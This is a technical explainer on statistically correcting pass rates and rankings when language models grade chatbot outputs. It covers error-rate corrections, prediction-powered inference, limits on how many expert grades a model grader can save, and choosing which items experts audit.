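Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the bias depends on the true pass rate. This grader's score is right only when θ is *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*), or 89%. The grader overrates chatbots with a true pass rate below 89% and underrates those above it. For example, a perfect chatbot would score 95%.

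The evaluator has to estimate *s* and *f* from expert grades, and small errors in these estimates can matter. If she estimated *f* at 0.45 instead of 0.40, the corrected pass rate would fall from 55% to about 50%. The correction is least stable when *s* and *f* are close, because it divides by their difference. If a grader passes 60% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, a one-point error in *p* becomes a five-point error in the result.

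### When the grader reverses a ranking

Correcting the scores doesn't always undo a reversed ranking, because the grader may make different errors on different chatbots. Here chatbot A is better than chatbot B, but B's mistakes are harder to spot:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 55% |
| Good replies that the grader passes | 95% | 95% |
| Bad replies that the grader passes | 20% | 50% |
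| Measured pass rate | 65% | 75% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 49% | 66% |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own error rates | 60% | 55% |

B's raw score is ten points higher. If the evaluator pools the expert grades for both chatbots, about 36% of bad replies pass, and correcting both scores with that figure widens B's lead to 17 points. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from both scores and divides both by the same number, so it can widen B's lead but never reverse it. The evaluator needs separate error rates for each chatbot.

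This also happens with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, using two larger models as graders. It measured each grader's quality by *s* − *f*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. This is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often.

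| Subject | Grader | *J* on Gemma's answers | *J* on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both graders were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Shared mistakes within a model family can't fully explain the gap, because Mistral Large had it too. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each tested model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify pooling, since a small sample can hide a real difference.

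*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that is right about 95% of each system's outputs can still score any one system up to five points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, the evaluator can therefore trust the order of two systems only if their scores differ by more than ten points. The paper also describes an extreme case of the distortion caused by using one model's answers as the answer key. If each question has two options and every tested system correctly answers all the questions that model does, the systems differ only on questions the key has wrong. The key marks their correct answers to those questions as wrong, so better systems score lower and the whole ranking reverses.

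Evaluators sometimes try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long replies, without expert grades. But if long replies win more often, the grader's verdicts alone can't show whether the grader favours length or the long replies are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) recommends testing the assumption of bias with a few trusted labels for each grader and task. Among the 15 model graders it studied, a bias towards long replies was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so a correction that helps with a cheap grader could bias the scores of a more capable one.

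### Prediction-powered inference

The evaluator can also correct an average without estimating *s* and *f*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that works as follows for pass rates:

1. The model grades all the replies, and the evaluator calculates its pass rate.
2. Experts grade a random sample of them.
3. Within the sample, the evaluator subtracts the model's pass rate from the experts'.
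4. She adds this difference to the model's pass rate on all the replies.

Say a model grades 10,000 replies and passes 70% of them. In a random sample of 200, it passes 73% and the experts pass 57%, which is 16 points lower. Subtracting 16 points from 70% gives an estimate that experts would pass 54% of all the replies. The method makes no assumption about why the model errs, but the sample must be random so that the model's bias in it matches, on average, its bias across all the replies. That no longer holds if the experts choose replies that interest them.

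A poor grader can make this estimate less precise than the expert grades alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, solves the problem by giving the model's grades a weight λ that depends on how well they predict the experts' grades. The estimate becomes

experts' average in the sample + λ × (model's average on all replies − model's average in the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the expert grades. When there are many model grades, the best λ is the covariance of the expert and model grades divided by the variance of the model grades. For the grader that passes 95% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, λ is about 0.65, and the estimate is 57 − 0.65 × 3, or 55%. The model passed a slightly larger share of replies in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests the sample was a little better than average and the experts' 57% is a little high.

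With the best weight and a very large number of model grades, *n* expert grades are as informative as

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades would be alone, where ρ is the correlation between the model's grades and the experts'. In the example, ρ is about 0.6, so 200 expert grades are worth about 313. If ρ were 0.3, they would be worth only about 220. An extra 113 expert grades is a useful gain when an expert needs over an hour for one comparison, as on GDPval, but the evaluator still has to pay for the first 200.

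The standard errors for this example, with 200 expert grades and 10,000 model grades, show how much the choice of method matters:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 3.5 |
| Correction with *s* and *f* | 4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 2.8 |

Correcting with *s* and *f* gives a worse estimate here than ignoring the model, because it uses the expert grades only to learn the model's error rates and not as direct evidence of the pass rate. The correction is still useful when the expert grades come from a different mix of replies, such as an older set with more bad ones. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid with such a set as long as *s* and *f* are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference would give a biased result with such a set.

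### A limit on what a model can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat the weighted version when all grades are pass or fail, the experts grade a random sample, and the method uses only the grades, not the content of the replies. They then derive a limit for new systems that may be better than their grader. If the model correctly grades at least 50% of a system's outputs, but no more than the system's true pass rate, ρ² is at most 0.5. The evaluator then needs at least half as many expert grades as she would without the model.

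An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose that 90 of 100 replies are good and that the grader grades 90 of the 100 correctly. At best, it fails all 10 bad replies and 10 good ones, so half of its fails are false alarms. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 200 expert grades combined with the grader's give an estimate as precise as 360 expert grades alone. High agreement doesn't guarantee any improvement, because a grader that passes everything is also right about 90 replies, but its grades don't vary and so can't make the estimate more precise.

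The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than the task itself, as it can be with an expert's rubric. With the error rates that MKA reported for its model grader, and a system that truly meets half the criteria, ρ would be about 0.91, and 200 expert grades would be worth about 1,150. If the system met 98% of the criteria and the grader's error rates stayed the same, those 200 grades would be worth only about 350, because real failures would be so rare that about half of the failures the grader reported would be false alarms.

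In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the saving stayed below a factor of two even in most cases where the limit didn't strictly apply. With pass-or-fail grades, the only exceptions were strong models grading Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the grader's confidence instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the model and also covers crowd workers. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the chatbot being graded, the crowd's grades can at most double the value of the expert grades.

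Disagreement among experts further limits the saving, because ρ² can't exceed the reliability of a single expert's grade. With the reliability of about 0.28 estimated for HealthBench, combining 200 physicians' grades with even a perfect model grader would give an estimate no more precise than about 278 physicians' grades alone.

### How many expert grades to plan for

Evaluators often collect expert grades only to check that a model agrees with them, and then report the model's grades alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this throws away the best data. She keeps the expert grades in the final estimate and works out in advance how many are necessary. If the evaluator would need *n*\* expert grades without a model, and the model grades *N* replies, her formula implies that she needs

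*n* = *n*\*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²*n*\*/*N*).

For a target of 200 and a ρ² of 0.7, she needs 65 expert grades if the model grades 2,000 replies. She needs at least 60, however many replies the model grades. The example is optimistic because a ρ² of 0.7 means a high correlation, 0.84. With a correlation of 0.6, she needs 129 expert grades even if the model grades 10,000 replies.

It also helps to have experts grade a larger share of the kinds of item that the model grades badly. Kim considers 500 items that the model grades well (ρ² of 0.8) and 500 that it grades badly (ρ² of 0.3). To match 200 expert grades, experts need to grade at least 94 items, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is modest. It reached 12.9% in the most favourable case Kim tried, and barely exceeded 2% when the model was only moderately better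 on one kind than the other.

These plans depend on an estimate of ρ from a small pilot study. If the estimate is too high, the evaluator will collect too few expert grades, and her result will be less precise than she planned.

The error rates *s* and *f* are uncertain too. Suppose experts have graded 50 replies and found ten bad ones, four of which the model grader passed. The best estimate of *f* is about 40%, but a 75% credible interval runs from about 26% to 58%, meaning that, given the data, there is a three in four chance that the true value is in that range. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the chatbot's failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, but only allow error rates within such intervals. This adds a little bias but reduces random error.

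The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. A version that also groups the items by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, and helped most when there were few expert grades. For an unbiased method, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more expert grades. But the intervals are fairly narrow. If two independent intervals each have a 75% chance of containing the true rate, there is a 44% chance that at least one misses. An evaluator who needs a trustworthy confidence interval, and not just a good estimate on average, may therefore prefer prediction-powered inference.

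### Which items should experts see?

A random sample is the safest way to estimate an average, but experts will spend most of their time on easy items. An evaluator who wants to improve the grading instructions or correct individual grades can send experts the items on which models disagree or lack confidence.

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between language models to improve the instructions for labelling what tutors do in maths lessons. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 utterances using an early version of the instructions, which had 30 possible labels. Two experts then labelled 120 of the utterances on which the models disagreed and explained their choices, without seeing the models' labels. Another model used the experts' explanations to revise the instructions, and the six models labelled 4,032 new utterances with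 the revised version.

| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model without experts | 53.1% |
| Revised by a model, with some changes checked by experts | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Revised by the experts over six months | 57.8% |
| Revised by a model from the experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |

The best method took each expert under three hours. It worked far better than having experts check a model's proposed changes, probably because the model had to guess how to resolve the difficult cases before any expert saw them.

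But the comparison with six months of work is misleading, because the same two experts had already done that work when they explained the 120 cases, and their explanations drew on what they had learned. The study also didn't try the method with 120 random cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing cases by disagreement. It covered one project and two experts, and other projects may differ.

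A model's confidence can also be used to choose which items it should grade. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set a confidence threshold for each model when it compares two outputs. They measured confidence by showing the model examples of several people's choices, one person at a time, and averaging its predictions. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it step by step, checking the model's verdicts above it against human choices on 500 items. They stopped when the disagreement rate could plausibly exceed a limit set in advance. For example, if a model disagrees with people on 5 of 100 items above the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%, which is still within a 10% limit.

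A cheap model grades first, and items on which its confidence falls below a threshold go to stronger models in turn. When Jung and colleagues required 90% agreement with people on summaries, the models graded 55.7% of the items, left the rest ungraded, and met the requirement in 90.8% of 1,000 random divisions of the data. GPT-4, using its own stated probabilities, graded 89.6% of the items but met the requirement in only 42.0% of the divisions.

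The guarantee covers only agreement with the majority of people, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that the majority makes. It also holds only on average over the items the models grade, so they could still be wrong about most replies of one rare but dangerous kind. The evaluator also can't leave the ungraded items out of her results. If the models grade 56% of a chatbot's replies, and the chatbot deserves a pass on 80% of those and 50% of the rest, its true pass rate is 67%, but she would report 80%. To avoid this error, someone has to grade at least a random sample of the items the models don't grade.

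### Checking the items on which graders agree

When graders all make the same mistake, sending an expert the grades they disagree on won't catch it, and sending the low-confidence ones often won't either. In the tutoring study, low disagreement didn't mean high accuracy. F1 on the ten labels with the least disagreement was only 0.66 with the early instructions and 0.73 with the best ones.

If the evaluator has enough past expert grades, she can train a program to predict which items the models will all get wrong. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the retailer Wayfair did this for a model that checks whether product photos meet 11 rules. The model ran in two modes, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Both modes were wrong on 20.9% of the test photos, so even a perfect choice between them would have been right on only 79.1%. The program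 was trained on 6,550 human-graded photos to predict these double failures. It sent 21.7% of the test photos to people, and overall accuracy was 82.8%, counting every human grade as correct.

That is hardly better than the 82.0% reached by using the model's stated confidence and sending 20.0% to people. Accuracy was only about 78% on the photos that the program left to the model, so the program still missed many shared errors. A program like this also can't learn to predict a kind of failure that doesn't appear in the past grades.

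A random audit can measure the errors that remain. Suppose a panel of models grades 10,000 replies, agrees on 8,000 and splits on 2,000. Experts grade 200 random replies from each group:

| | Panel unanimous | Panel split |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Graded by experts | 200 | 200 |
| Panel's majority verdict wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Estimated errors in the whole group | 400 | 600 |

The panel is far more accurate when it is unanimous, but unanimous replies are so common that they contain 40% of all the errors. The estimate of 400 errors in this group is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 190 to 720. Even if the experts had found no errors in the 200 unanimous replies they checked, the group could still contain about 120.

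The same expert grades can correct the panel's average score. In Kim's method, the evaluator takes the difference between the expert's grade and the panel's grade on each reply an expert sees, then divides it by the chance that the reply would be sent to an expert. A correction to a split reply therefore counts for 10 replies, and a correction to a unanimous reply counts for 40. The method works only if every reply has some chance of reaching an expert, so it can't give an unbiased score if experts see only the split replies.

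Experts in the audit shouldn't see the panel's verdict, since a unanimous pass might sway them. Their own errors also matter more here than elsewhere. An expert who wrongly disagrees with 3% of correct verdicts will report about six false errors among the 200 unanimous replies, where the panel made only ten real ones. Having a second expert review only the replies where the first disagreed with the panel would remove some of the false errors, but it wouldn't find any real ones the first expert missed. If the budget allows, it is better to have several experts grade every reply in the audit.
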